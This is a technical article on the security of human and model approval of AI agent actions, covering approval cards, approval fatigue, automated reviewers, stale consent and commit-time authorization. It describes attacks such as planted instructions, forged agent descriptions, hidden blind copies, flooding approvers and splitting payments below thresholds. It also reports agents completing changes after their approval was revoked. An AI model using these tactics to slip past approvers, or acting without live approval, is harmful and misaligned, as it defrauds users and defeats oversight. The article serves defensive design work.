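Most approval requests from coding agents are for commands. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in production show the raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found 31 in which the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. Someone who approves `python3 setup.py`, for example, approves whatever code that script contains. Trusted rendering alone doesn't solve this, because the stored call contains only the command.

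### Testing the cards

Kodathala and colleagues tested both kinds of card using simple programs and language models as approvers. They didn't test the cards on people, so their figures don't show how often a person would catch an attack.

The tests with approver programs used AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which planted text is meant to redirect an agent during office, travel, banking and chat tasks. They replayed the benchmark's correct calls through the gateway and inserted the attacker's calls just before the user's last important one, which gave 609 combinations of task and attack. The agent always claimed to be making the call that the user expected, and the approver program compared what it saw with the task. When the agent wrote the card, 54% of the attacks succeeded. With ASU's card, 3% succeeded, all of them actions that the policy allowed without asking, such as fetching a web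 page.

No person checks as reliably as that program, which compares the whole card with the one the right call would have produced and never misses a difference. The researchers therefore treat its result as an upper bound. They also tried a program that believes the agent's text whenever the card includes any. Attacks on this second program succeeded at a rate of 0.54 with either card, and at 0.05 once the researchers removed the agent's explanation from ASU's card. A warning label doesn't protect an approver who ignores it, which is a good reason to leave the explanation off approval cards for payments.

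Showing the approver only part of the call is also risky. In one test, the approver was a program that read the main fields and sometimes missed a change. It approved 20% of attacks when the card showed only the payee and amount, compared with 6% when it saw the full card. The agent described its actions honestly in that test, but the short card omitted details such as an extra email recipient.

Fifteen language models from nine vendors each judged 23 attacks and 11 harmless near misses, which are requests that look odd but match what the user asked for. The models saw the user's task with either the agent's description, the trusted card, or the trusted card without the agent's explanation. Four runs per model produced 6,120 decisions.

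| Share of requests that the models refused | Agent's description | Trusted card |
|---|---|---|
| All attacks | 0.30 | 0.98 |
| Extra recipient in a minor field | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Forged description | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Harmful part hidden by padding | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Harmless near misses | 0.00 | 0.16 |

In one attack, the user asked the agent to send a report to their boss, and the agent added a blind copy to an outside address. All 15 models approved the email when shown the agent's description and refused it when shown the trusted card. Most of the descriptions contained nothing to catch, so the low score for descriptions doesn't mean the models were careless. When the agent's text repeated a look-alike web address, the models refused 96% of those attacks even without the card. With the card, they did worst when the attacker had replaced a visible value with a plausible one, such as an account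 number with two digits swapped, and refused 88% of those attacks. The forged account for invoice 4417 is an attack of this kind.

The models refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because of an artefact of the test. To keep real content out, 16 of the 34 requests had a placeholder where the text of a message or file would go. The card displayed the placeholder and the agent's description didn't, and in 88 of the 103 refusals the model objected that the agent was about to send a placeholder instead of a report. Without those refusals, the rate would be about 2%. The artefact explains little of the improvement in catching attacks, since the card would still score 0.92 if every attack refusal that mentioned a placeholder counted as a miss.

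### Approval fatigue and flooding

An accurate card doesn't help an approver who has stopped reading it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts. That rate could mean that nearly all the commands are safe, so Anthropic also ran an experiment. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

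Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the prompts, and the testers had less to lose than a real developer because they were not working on their own code. But independent studies have had similar results. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agents' proposed code changes. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. The approval rate for human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same period. The agents may have earned some of the increase in approval, but the drop in comments suggests that reviewers also looked less closely.

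Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of these, 64% said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The share was similar among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code (61%) and those who didn't (67%). It was higher among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents (70%) than among those who didn't (43%). Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line lists of changes, less often approved destructive commands and access to secrets without close review. Wu and colleagues think this is because a diff gives people something concrete to check. The answers are self-reported, the sample doesn't represent developers in general, and the survey cannot show causation.

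*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) offers the most relevant evidence for payments, because its 113 participants worked outside the software industry and saw accurate, plain-language descriptions. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to decide about every action approved those seven 40% of the time. For example, 12 of 34 let the agent read recent bank transactions. No real money or data was at risk, and some participants may have considered the extra actions helpful. Even so, people evidently still make many bad approvals when the card is accurate.

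A compromised agent can exploit tired approvers by flooding them with requests until one gets through. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an agent that makes up to 30 different harmful requests in a session, with an approver program that sometimes misses a problem. Without limits, the attack always succeeded. With ASU's limits, it succeeded 45% to 60% of the time. The gateway allows one pending card per session and three per user, merges identical requests, accepts at most six calls a minute, and locks a session out after three denials.

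Limits like these reduce the number of attempts but don't improve the approver's judgment of each one. If an approver wrongly accepts one in five harmful requests, the probability of accepting at least one of three is 1 − 0.8³, or about 0.49.

Asking only about consequential actions seems the obvious way to keep people alert, and Cloudflare recommends it. But the choice of actions matters more than the number of prompts. Some of Yan's participants set their own rules in advance and saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, yet they approved 67% of the unrequested actions that reached them. (This isn't a clean comparison, since their own rules determined which actions those were.)

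Kodathala and colleagues simulated the same trade-off, assuming that each prompt makes the approver more likely to approve the next one. Attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when the gateway asked about everything, 62% when it asked about nothing, and 31% when it asked only about amounts and new payees. Of those 31 percentage points, 25 came from actions that no longer needed approval. The ranking of the three policies changes with the assumptions about approver fatigue.

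An agent can also get around a threshold on amounts by splitting a large payment into small ones. In the simulations, splitting a payment into ten of $50 always worked until the gateway also limited the total over ten minutes, after which it always failed. For invoice 4417, the runtime could let the agent read the archive freely but ask the approver about any payment to a new account, however small.

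### Language models as approvers

If people approve nearly everything, a developer can let a model decide instead. Claude Code's auto mode does this, and it became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the built-in starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283. In October Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps. OpenAI released a similar feature for its Codex agent in April.

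Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version of auto mode that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent can read files, and edit those inside the project, without review. Other actions go to a classifier, which first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and then reasons more carefully about anything it flags. The classifier receives the user's messages and the bare tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's text so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action, which is also the reason for a trusted card.

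Evidence is mixed on whether that text does harm. Anthropic found that including both it and tool results made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. In Kodathala and colleagues' tests, removing the explanation from the trusted card changed at most two of 34 decisions for any model. A short, labelled explanation is probably easier to discount than a whole transcript.

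*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives OpenAI's reasons for using a separate reviewer. The main agent is trying to finish the task, so it may treat an approval as an obstacle, while the reviewer only decides whether the action should run. Codex works inside a sandbox and needs approval only to go outside it. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 720 went to the reviewer. The reviewer refused seven, and in three of those cases Codex stopped to ask the user.

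In Anthropic's experiment, the model in auto mode also blocked dangerous commands at a steady rate as sessions got longer. It blocked 937 of the 1,053, or 89%. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so a second check by them would have added very little.

Anthropic's newest models resist planted instructions mostly without help from auto mode. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 720 attacks in July 2026, and none succeeded against these models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded with no permission checks at all. The same test gives better evidence for OpenAI's reviewer, since turning on Auto-review cut successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19% to 6%.

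The main argument against automated approvers is that they misjudge consent. The earlier version of auto mode missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. *Ajar* (2026), a study of agent defences, found that auto mode allowed every call tested when the instruction was in the user's own input. This is partly intended, and OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* likewise describes a reviewer that can approve high-risk actions if the user has sufficiently authorised them. But an approver could easily mistake a request to pay invoice 4417 for consent to pay whatever account the invoice lists.

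Vague requests make this harder. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test of auto mode with Claude Sonnet 4.6 that varied how precisely the user worded the task. Auto mode reportedly let through 81% of the risky actions, some of which never reached the classifier. The figure is weak evidence because the account is second-hand, it covers an older version, and another language model did most of the labelling. Still, it suggests that the 17% depends heavily on which actions Anthropic tested.

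Trębacz and colleagues report that their system caught 90.3% of overeager actions in a synthetic test set, but that red-teamers misled it into approving commands. The researchers say it should not count as protection against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could make its request look harmless or do the damage inside the sandbox.

Both products stop an agent after repeated refusals. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation. A Codex user can then approve one refused action for a single retry.

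In the third group of Yan's study, a model allowed routine actions and referred doubtful ones to the participant. The model referred all seven unrequested actions, and people approved them 46% of the time. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. For a first payment to a new account, a model could reasonably screen the call and refuse it, but a person should approve it, using a card that shows the account.

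## Approved calls whose effects have changed

A call can match its approval in every field and still do something that nobody approved. Suppose `pay_supplier` takes a supplier number and pays whichever account the supplier record lists as the default. When the approver agrees to pay €200 for invoice 4417, the card correctly shows ACCT-A. Somebody then changes the default to ACCT-B. The call still contains the same supplier, invoice and amount, so its digest matches, but the money goes to ACCT-B.

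*Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls this failure stale consent and lists several causes. An alias can expand differently, for example when somebody joins a mailing list after the approver has allowed an email to it. A query can match more records, so "pay every invoice due this week" might cover one invoice at approval and three when the agent acts. A default value can change, and so can a record that the call refers to but doesn't contain, such as the supplier's. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) adds the case where an operator replaces the tool itself while a call is waiting. Its design stops a call that no longer matches the tool instead of redirecting it to the new version.

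A check for changed effects does not detect a withdrawn approval, so the runtime has to check separately whether the approval still stands. Suppose the approver learns that the company disputes invoice 4417 and withdraws the approval just before the payment goes out. The account and the amount still match what the card showed, so the check for changed effects would pass.

### What the fields of a call leave out

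Some calls have an unapproved effect even though nothing changes after the approval. Git, the version control program, can run a script called a hook before each commit, and some projects use a hook that adds every changed file to the commit. *Approval Laundering* tested this in a project containing a source file and some scratch notes with an edit that the user hadn't selected for the commit. Claude Code, version 2.1.197, had permission to run exactly one command, `git commit -m "wip"`, and worked on a harmless coding task. In 9 of 20 runs (45%), the notes ended up in the commit.

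The agent never widened the command. In eight of the nine runs it issued the approved text word for word, and in the ninth it added a harmless status command at the end. In ten other runs it tried a narrower commit, such as one limited to the source file, which Claude Code blocked because the text didn't match the approved command. In the remaining run it didn't try to commit. Every commit that went through therefore included the notes, and the 45% measures how often the agent used the approved wording.

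The study then added a token that ties each approval to seven recorded fields: the principal, agent, session, tool, arguments, scope and expiry time. When the 20 runs were replayed with this check, it stopped only the run with the extra status command, which lowered the rate to 40%. In the other eight, all seven fields matched the approval. The hook isn't one of the fields, so neither comparing them nor comparing a digest of them can detect it. In a live session with the token active, the check blocked five of the agent's six commands and allowed the approved commit, which again included the notes.

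The figures come from a working draft of 22 September 2026 that tested a single product. The author planted the hook, so the 45% doesn't estimate how often this happens in ordinary projects. The runs weren't fully independent, because each one inherited the machine's plugins and a summary of an earlier session. These caveats affect the rate but not the reason the token missed the hook.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this limit in *Agent Approval Laundering*, a separate paper despite its title. If two executions have identical approval records but need different decisions, no rule based only on the record can decide both correctly. For example, the same install command might just unpack files in one project but run a script from an outside package in another.

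They also measured how much information from outside the record could help a runtime identify a call's effects. Of 111 approvals that they compared with what ran, 40 left out at least one kind of effect, such as writing files or using the network. Adding general knowledge of what each command does reduced this number to 17, and reading the project's configuration reduced it to 13.

### Approving the effect instead of the call

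EffectGuard, the wrapper that *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* introduces, asks people to approve effects. It works in three steps:

1. **Dry run.** The wrapper works out what a risky call would do without doing it. For invoice 4417, it looks up the default account and arrives at "€200 to ACCT-A".
2. **Approval.** A person approves this resolved effect.
3. **Check before execution.** The wrapper resolves the effect again and lets the call run only if the new effect lies within the approved one.

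In symbols, the last step requires

E(commit) ⊆ E(approved).

If the default account is now ACCT-B, the payment isn't part of the approved effect and the wrapper stops it. If a query matched twelve invoices at approval and now matches only eleven of those, the call can proceed, but a thirteenth invoice would block it. Allowing smaller effects makes sense for a batch of payments, but not for every action. Someone who approved cancelling an order and placing a new one wouldn't want only the cancellation.

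The evaluation used tool calls that language models had proposed, in four controlled domains and with four API designs. APIs that accept a dynamic handle, such as a query or "the default account", which the tool looks up only when it runs, created substantially more opportunities for stale consent than APIs that take a concrete target. A company can therefore avoid much of the problem by having `pay_supplier` require an account number.

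Approving the tool, the session or the arguments let through unsafe, broadened effects in 7.8% of 1,377 valid proposals. EffectGuard let through none and blocked no harmless cases. Locking the approval to a snapshot of the state prevented every unsafe effect too, but it also blocked harmless calls. Looking up the arguments first and approving the resulting values applied to only 49.0% of cases, and it still failed when a default or the target of a pointer changed. For example, resolving "the default account" to record 12 doesn't help if somebody then edits record 12.

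The 7.8% rate depends on how often the test domains changed between approval and execution, so it doesn't predict the rate in a real company. EffectGuard's perfect score depends on accurate dry runs, which are easier to get from a controlled test domain than from a bank.

### When a dry run is unavailable or wrong

Some outside services offer no preview. If a bank can't preview a transfer, for example, the runtime can resolve only the part it controls, such as the account number it's about to send.

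In other cases, rehearsing the call would itself have effects. Installing a software package can run scripts, and the surest way to learn what they do is to run them. A sandbox limits the damage, but a script may behave differently there. A preview can also be incomplete. If it listed the files selected for a Git commit without running the hook, it would omit the scratch notes that the hook adds, and the approver would trust the commit more than they should.

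Reading configuration files helps, but some effects are still missed. In 17 workflows that Zhang and colleagues had set aside for testing, predictions made before execution reduced the number of effects missing from the approval from ten to three. Predictions can also include effects that don't occur, such as the network access predicted for one package installation from general knowledge of the command. False warnings like this add to the prompts that approvers learn to ignore.

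For queries, the runtime can keep the approved list of records instead of running the query again. *VirtualSet* (2026) fixes the records before any of the action's code runs. Its guarantee holds only if that code changes only the record it receives, so it doesn't cover an update that also modifies a linked record.

### Which changes should block a call

Even a good preview goes out of date, so the runtime needs a rule for which later changes matter. A payment should stop if the supplier record has a new bank account, but not if it only has a new phone number. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) compared three rules on a PostgreSQL database, using 16 kinds of infrastructure operation such as deleting a file or granting a role.

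| Rule | The write fails if | Harmless changes that blocked it |
|---|---|---|
| Global counter | anything in the system has changed | 100% |
| Record version | the record has changed | 80% |
| Safety condition | the facts that make the action safe no longer hold | 0% |

All three rules ran inside the database operation that performed the write, and they prevented every unsafe write in the conditions they were designed for. When Zheng and colleagues instead ran the check as a separate step before the write and timed changes to fall between the two, 45.5% of writes were unsafe, the same as with no check.

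The safety condition looks like the best of the three, but it covers only the hazards its author thought of. When Zheng and colleagues added five hazards outside the declared conditions, such as changes in other tables, the conditions missed all five. Checking the record's version doesn't require anyone to list hazards in advance, at least for changes to the record itself. For the payment, a reasonable condition would be that the default account is still ACCT-A and invoice 4417 is still unpaid, with a version check added if false alarms would cause little trouble.

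The runtime should also record the version number itself rather than rely on the model for it. In the same study, each model stated which version it had read. When the database compared the current version with the model's number, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, but none did when it used the number the runtime had recorded. In 43.7% of proposals, Phi-4-mini, a small model, wrote a different number from the one it had seen, and sometimes that number happened to match the new version. The Qwen and Gemma models nearly always copied the number correctly.

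### One complete justification at the moment of the write

None of these checks detects a withdrawn approval. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) gives the example of an agent that prepares a software release. The owner revokes the only approval, but the software and its destination stay the same, so a version check passes and the release goes out.

Santos-Grueiro proposes a stricter rule, commit-time authorization (CTA). At the moment a change becomes permanent, at least one complete and current justification must cover that exact change. A justification has up to five parts:

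| Part | What it establishes | Example for invoice 4417 |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | a live approval names this exact effect | the approver agreed to this payment and hasn't withdrawn |
| Premises | the facts behind the approval still hold | the supplier record hasn't changed |
| Dependencies | the steps that had to come first are complete | the warehouse has confirmed the delivery |
| Binding | the request is the one that the grant covers | the supplier, invoice and amount match |
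| Eligibility | the agent may still use this path | nobody has cancelled this run |

The grant and the binding are always mandatory, and the policy for each kind of action decides which other parts it needs. All the parts must belong to the same justification, for a reason that is easiest to see in an example. Santos-Grueiro's version concerns a ticket in a ticketing system, but the same thing can happen with a supplier record:

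- The record is at version 7 and lists ACCT-A. The approver gives approval 3 for a payment of €200 to the supplier's default account.
- Somebody changes the default to ACCT-B, which makes it version 8. The approver gives approval 4 for the same payment on the basis of the new record.
- The approver phones the supplier, learns that ACCT-B is a forgery, and revokes approval 4. Nobody thinks of revoking approval 3.

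| | Approval 3 | Approval 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the approval live? | yes | no |
| Record version it rests on | 7 | 8 |
| Is that version current? | no | yes |

A program that checks each part separately looks for a live approval for this payment and finds approval 3. It then looks for evidence for the current version of the record and finds the evidence that came with approval 4. Both findings are correct and both documents are genuine, but by combining them the program authorises a payment to ACCT-B that the approver has just rejected. Santos-Grueiro calls this evidence pooling.

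The difference between the two checks is the order of the quantifiers. CTA requires that

there is a justification J such that every required part of J is valid,

while the faulty check requires only that

for every required part, there is some justification J whose part is valid.

CTA prevents pooling by requiring each part of a justification to carry that justification's identifier. Here the live grant carries the identifier for approval 3 and the current version carries the one for approval 4, so the payment fails the check. If approval 4 were still live, its justification would be complete and the payment could go ahead, even though approval 3 was out of date.

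Santos-Grueiro found pooling only in constructed cases, but *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a similar fault in a generated program. The program stored a separate permission decision for each request but only one version number for all of them. After the permissions changed, checking request A updated the shared version number, which made the old decision for request B look current. Request B could then run without permission. The program had passed its original tests.

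### How CommitGate enforces the rule

Santos-Grueiro's implementation, CommitGate, sits in front of the sink, the component that makes a change permanent. It collects signed statements from the services responsible for each fact. The agent can pass along the identifier of a justification but cannot write or alter the statements. CommitGate selects one complete justification, and the sink then repeats the check in the same atomic step as the write, because the approver might revoke the approval just after the first check.

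The sink's check provides the protection, so a service that performs all the checks itself doesn't need CommitGate to be safe. In 96 scripted runs on three small test systems, sinks that checked the full justification refused every unauthorised write with or without CommitGate, and allowed all 12 authorised ones. CommitGate mainly adds shared selection code and a clearer reason for each refusal.

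One atomic step cannot easily cover two separate services. If one service keeps the approvals and another makes the payments, the approval service issues a reservation, a short-lived, single-use permission for one exact effect. The payment service uses up the reservation as it makes the payment. A reservation can remain valid after the approval behind it has ended. In one test, a reservation issued at tick 10 of a simulated clock was due to expire at tick 12. The approval was revoked at tick 11, but the payment service would still have accepted the reservation until tick 12.

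A company that needs revocation to take effect immediately therefore needs revocable reservations or a write that both services coordinate.

### Seventeen fixed faults

Santos-Grueiro looked for these failures in published security advisories and found 17, covering Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12 of them, the product executed something that the approval had never covered, such as arguments that the approval prompt didn't show, and nothing had changed after the approval. Binding the approval to the exact action and displaying that action in full addresses these faults.

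In the other five, something changed after the approval and the product went ahead anyway. For example, OpenClaw ran an approved script whose contents had been rewritten since the approval, and it carried out a queued action after the operator had tightened the policy. In Cursor, an approval for a tool server remained valid after someone edited the command that started the server.

Vendors have fixed the faults in all 17 advisories. The OpenClaw fixes appeared in versions from 2026.2.14 to 2026.8.1. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so the set doesn't indicate how common such faults are across products. Santos-Grueiro matched each fix to a part of CTA. In 14 cases, the fix checks something that CTA requires of every policy. In the other three, it checks a premise, such as the contents of a script, and CTA would have caught the fault only if the policy's author had listed that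 premise.

### Whether agents notice the change

Santos-Grueiro tested whether five models would notice that an approval had lapsed and stop by themselves. The system prompt for the 18 tasks allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the party responsible for the approval or one of its conditions withdrew or changed it. Depending on the run, the agent received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for checking the status. The table gives the number of runs, out of 36 unless marked, in which the model completed the task with an unauthorised change.

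| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |

The totals for Fable are lower because its provider refused some of the runs.

The agent could not detect some changes without a signal, so those runs show only that it continued. But in 14 of the 36 runs, it could have found the change with its ordinary reading tools. GPT still made an unauthorised change in eight of these and Sonnet in nine.

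A notice worked well for the three stronger models. The status tool helped mainly GPT, which used it after the change in 34 of 36 runs, compared with 12 for Sonnet. When Qwen failed despite a notice, it had usually sent the final write together with the preparatory step, before any notice could arrive. Even a model that checks the approval carefully will miss a revocation that comes after its last check.

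Ordinary test scores don't reveal the failure. Santos-Grueiro also used three tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service work, and revoked the agent's permission just before its first change. Gemma, GPT, Fable and Sonnet each made the unauthorised change in all three runs. The official scorer gave all 12 runs full credit because it checks only the final database.

### Results in OpenHands and LangChain

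OpenHands is an open-source platform for coding agents. Version 1.47.0 of its software development kit runs every pending action after the user confirms, without checking the approval again. Santos-Grueiro had the five models fix two old bugs in a Python library, test the fix and publish it. A separate release service held the permissions.

When the service did not check permissions, GPT, Fable and Sonnet published to production in all 12 runs in which the owner had silently revoked approval. Their code passed the tests each time. When the service checked permission as part of the final write, none of the revoked releases reached production, and all 12 releases with a valid approval did. After a refusal, the agents published to a staging area in 11 of the 12 runs and stopped in the other. They had separate permission for staging, and their instructions named it as the fallback, so the result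 doesn't show what they would do without an authorised alternative. Qwen and Gemma rarely got as far as publishing.

LangChain's approval step, in version 1.4.4, matches approvals to waiting calls by position and doesn't recheck the approval or the outside state before running them. In 23 model-driven runs, the owner changed the facts while a call waited for approval, and LangChain then executed all 28 affected writes without authority. The models couldn't have prevented these writes because they had no turn between the change and the execution. In matching runs, CommitGate's adapter refused all 28.

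The protected version also refused writes that a person might have accepted. Its policy tied each approval to the version of the whole ticket, so a change to a field that the agent had never read cancelled the approval. When a model put two approved writes to one ticket in a single message, the first write advanced the version, so the second failed. Zheng and colleagues measured this kind of overblocking for version checks. Tying each approval to less of the ticket's state would reduce it. *LEANGUARD* (2026), for example, ties each confirmation to a revision number that covers only the state on which authorisation depends.

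### Delay and the limits of the proofs

CommitGate took 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer to admit a request than a simpler program that made the same checks. The complete path, including the reservation and the write, took 47 to 57 milliseconds, of which CommitGate accounted for less than one millisecond on average. A runtime that makes no such checks would have to add most of that path.

Contention causes more rework. When 16 workers held reservations for the same version of one record, only one write succeeded, because it advanced the version and made the other 15 reservations out of date. Each of those 15 requests needs a new justification and perhaps another decision from a person.

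Santos-Grueiro checked the design with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The main theorem states that every write in the sink's log had a complete, valid justification at the moment it happened. It holds under these assumptions:

- Every protected write goes through the sink.
- The sink checks the justification and makes the change in one atomic step.
- The policy lists every fact that matters and trusts the right service for each.

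Ruling out the combination of approvals 3 and 4 also requires the services to issue accurate statements with unique identifiers, and each statement must name the record version at which the approver actually gave the approval. If a service reused an identifier, the combined justification could pass as valid. The limit on how long a reservation can outlive its approval also requires the services' clocks to agree within a known margin.

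The proofs cover a model of the system, not the Python programs, recovery after a crash or changes of policy. Santos-Grueiro's two prototypes with separate approval and resource services also don't meet the assumption about honest statements. Lean also can't check whether a policy is complete. If the policy for `pay_supplier` omitted the default account and the record version, CommitGate would still pay ACCT-B, and the theorem would still hold.

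## Resuming a paused run and failing closed

If the person who approves invoice 4417 is on holiday, the run may stay paused for days. Cloudflare describes approval steps that can wait for months or years. By the time an answer arrives, the process that started the run may have restarted or been updated. The runtime therefore has to save the run, find it again and decide whether the answer still permits the payment. It fails closed if it refuses the payment whenever a required check fails, produces an error or cannot finish.

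### What a checkpoint contains

A checkpoint records what the agent has done and what comes next. LangChain's *StateSnapshot* lists the fields of a checkpoint in LangGraph, a framework for building agents as graphs of steps called nodes. The fields include the current values of the agent's data, the nodes due to run next, the creation time and a reference to the previous checkpoint. For the payment, the data would include the conversation with the model and the waiting `pay_supplier` call.

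The OpenAI Agents SDK saves the application's data together with the approvals so far, usage figures and the state of any nested agents. OpenAI advises developers to keep secrets out of the application data unless they want them included in the saved run. LangGraph can encrypt its checkpoints, but LangChain describes this as optional. Controlling who can change a checkpoint matters at least as much as keeping it secret, because some runtimes execute whatever arguments the checkpoint contains.

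A checkpoint also has to survive until someone answers the approval request. According to LangChain's *Persistence*, checkpoints that LangGraph keeps in memory disappear when the process restarts. Losing a pending request this way is inconvenient but safe if the runtime requests approval again instead of treating the action as approved.

### Three ways to continue

Frameworks differ in how they get from a checkpoint back to a running agent. The descriptions here follow their documentation as of October 2026.

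To resume a paused run with the OpenAI SDK, the application loads the saved state, records an approval or rejection against the ID of a particular tool call, and passes the state back to the SDK, which continues from the point of interruption. If the application answers only some of the pending requests, the others pause the run again. OpenAI tells developers to resume from the state rather than start a new user turn. A "yes" in a new chat message would reach the model as text without approving a particular payment.

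LangGraph reruns a paused node from its beginning when the run resumes. If the node emails a supplier before it asks for approval, the supplier gets a second email. LangChain therefore recommends placing side effects after the pause or making them safe to repeat.

Rerunning a node can also attach an answer to the wrong question, because LangGraph matches answers to the questions within a node by position. Suppose a node contains two questions, first whether to email the supplier and then whether to pay. The approver says yes to the email. If the rerun skips the email question because some condition has changed, the payment question comes first and receives the stored "yes". LangChain warns developers not to skip or reorder questions for this reason.

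*Agent interrupts* describes two ways a developer can resume a paused tool call in Genkit, Google's framework for AI applications. *Restart* runs the tool again from the beginning with the approver's answer attached, while *respond* supplies a result without running the tool. Before doing either, Genkit checks the request against the session's history and rejects forged calls. The Go version also rejects calls from an earlier turn. These checks establish which call the answer is for but don't verify who gave it, so the application still has to authenticate the approver.

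Genkit's Python example for a bank gives the model a `userApproval` tool and a `transfer_money` tool, and instructs the model to call the first before the second. The transfer function doesn't check for an approval, so a model that ignored the instruction could move the money without asking. The better choice for payments is `ToolApproval`, an add-on described on the same page that pauses every tool outside an approved list.

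Temporal is a durable-execution system, meaning it records the result of each completed step so that it can recover. Temporal's *Event History walkthrough with the Go SDK* explains that the workflow code runs again after a crash but takes those results from the history instead of repeating the steps. An agent that had already fetched invoice 4417 would get the invoice from the history and continue from there.

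Replay works only if the code produces the same steps in the same order each time. Mistral AI, whose Workflows product also uses replay, lists the current time and random numbers as typical causes of differences. If either changes the steps on replay, the workflow fails.

| System | Where the run continues | What links an answer to its action | Limit on waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | at the interruption | the tool call's ID | none in the guide |
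| LangGraph | at the start of the node | position within the node, or an ID for parallel questions | none |
| Genkit | at the start of the tool, or after it | tool name and reference, plus the input for a restart | none |
| Temporal's approval example | after the last recorded step | the request's ID | five minutes by default |

van Dongen (2026), in *Agent checkpointing is far from production-grade resiliency*, argues that replay is much safer. If a tool calls an outside service, sends an email and crashes before writing to a database, a checkpoint from before the tool doesn't show that the first two steps happened. Van Dongen writes for Restate, a company that sells a replay-based system, but the criticism of coarse checkpoints is sound. Replay narrows the gap without closing it, since a crash can still fall between an effect and the record of it.

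Code updates can cause problems for all these methods. In van Dongen's example, an update changes a fraud tool's scoring scale from 0–10 to 0–100. An agent that resumes with an old score of 10 would mistake a highly suspicious transaction for a safe one. Temporal's *Develop code that durably executes* recommends replay tests, which check whether changed code still fits earlier histories. These tests could easily miss the new scale because the steps stay the same. OpenAI advises storing a version marker with each paused run and using it to select the matching code. The SDK's JavaScript guide suggests installing two versions of the SDK side by side.

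### A procedure for resuming the payment

A careful runtime could handle an answer about invoice 4417 in three ways. `LEAVE` rejects the request without changing the run, `RELEASE` returns the run to waiting so the approver can decide again, and `CANCEL` closes the request without paying.

```
resume(run_id, answer, credentials):
    # 1. Authenticate the caller
    person = authenticate(credentials)
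    if person is not known:                      LEAVE

    # 2. Verify the saved state
    saved = load(run_id)
    if intact(saved) != yes:                     LEAVE
    if supported_version(saved) != yes:          LEAVE

    # 3. Claim the run, so that only one worker resumes it
    if claim(run_id) != yes:                     LEAVE
    saved = load(run_id)
    if intact(saved) != yes:                     CANCEL
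    if supported_version(saved) != yes:          CANCEL

    # 4. Match the pending action
    if answer.request_id != saved.request_id:    RELEASE
    if answer.digest != digest(saved.action):    RELEASE

    # 5. Check the decision
    if may_decide(person, saved.action) != yes:  RELEASE
    if answer.decision == deny:                  CANCEL
    if answer.decision != approve:               RELEASE

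    # 6. Check expiry and current policy
    if still_in_date(saved) != yes:              CANCEL
    result = policy(saved.action, current_facts())
    if result == deny:                           CANCEL
    if result != allow:                          RELEASE

    # 7. Write the audit record, then use up the approval
    if record(person, answer) != stored:         RELEASE
    if consume(answer) != yes:                   RELEASE

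    # 8. Execute the stored action
    execute(saved.action)
```

Each condition compares the result with the one value that permits the payment. If the code checked only for `deny`, an error or an empty reply would let the payment through. The table gives the outcome of each check.

| Check | If the result is no | If it times out or returns something unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Caller's identity | reject the request | reject the request; the caller can try again |
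| Saved state and version | keep the state for an operator to inspect | leave the run paused and try again later |
| Claim | stop, because another worker has the run | read the run's status before trying again |
| Match with the pending action | show the current action and ask again | ask again |
| Approver's authority | ask someone who may decide | leave the payment waiting |
| Decision | cancel the payment and tell the model | keep waiting until the request expires |
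| Expiry | cancel the request | treat the request as expired |
| Current policy | cancel the payment | leave the payment waiting |
| Audit record | leave the payment waiting | leave it waiting, even if the record may exist |
| Single use | ask for a new approval | ask for a new approval |
| Execution | tell the model that the bank refused | find out whether the money has left before trying again |

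The runtime can fail closed in every case above the last row. In the last row, it has already sent the instruction, which may have taken effect even if there was a timeout.

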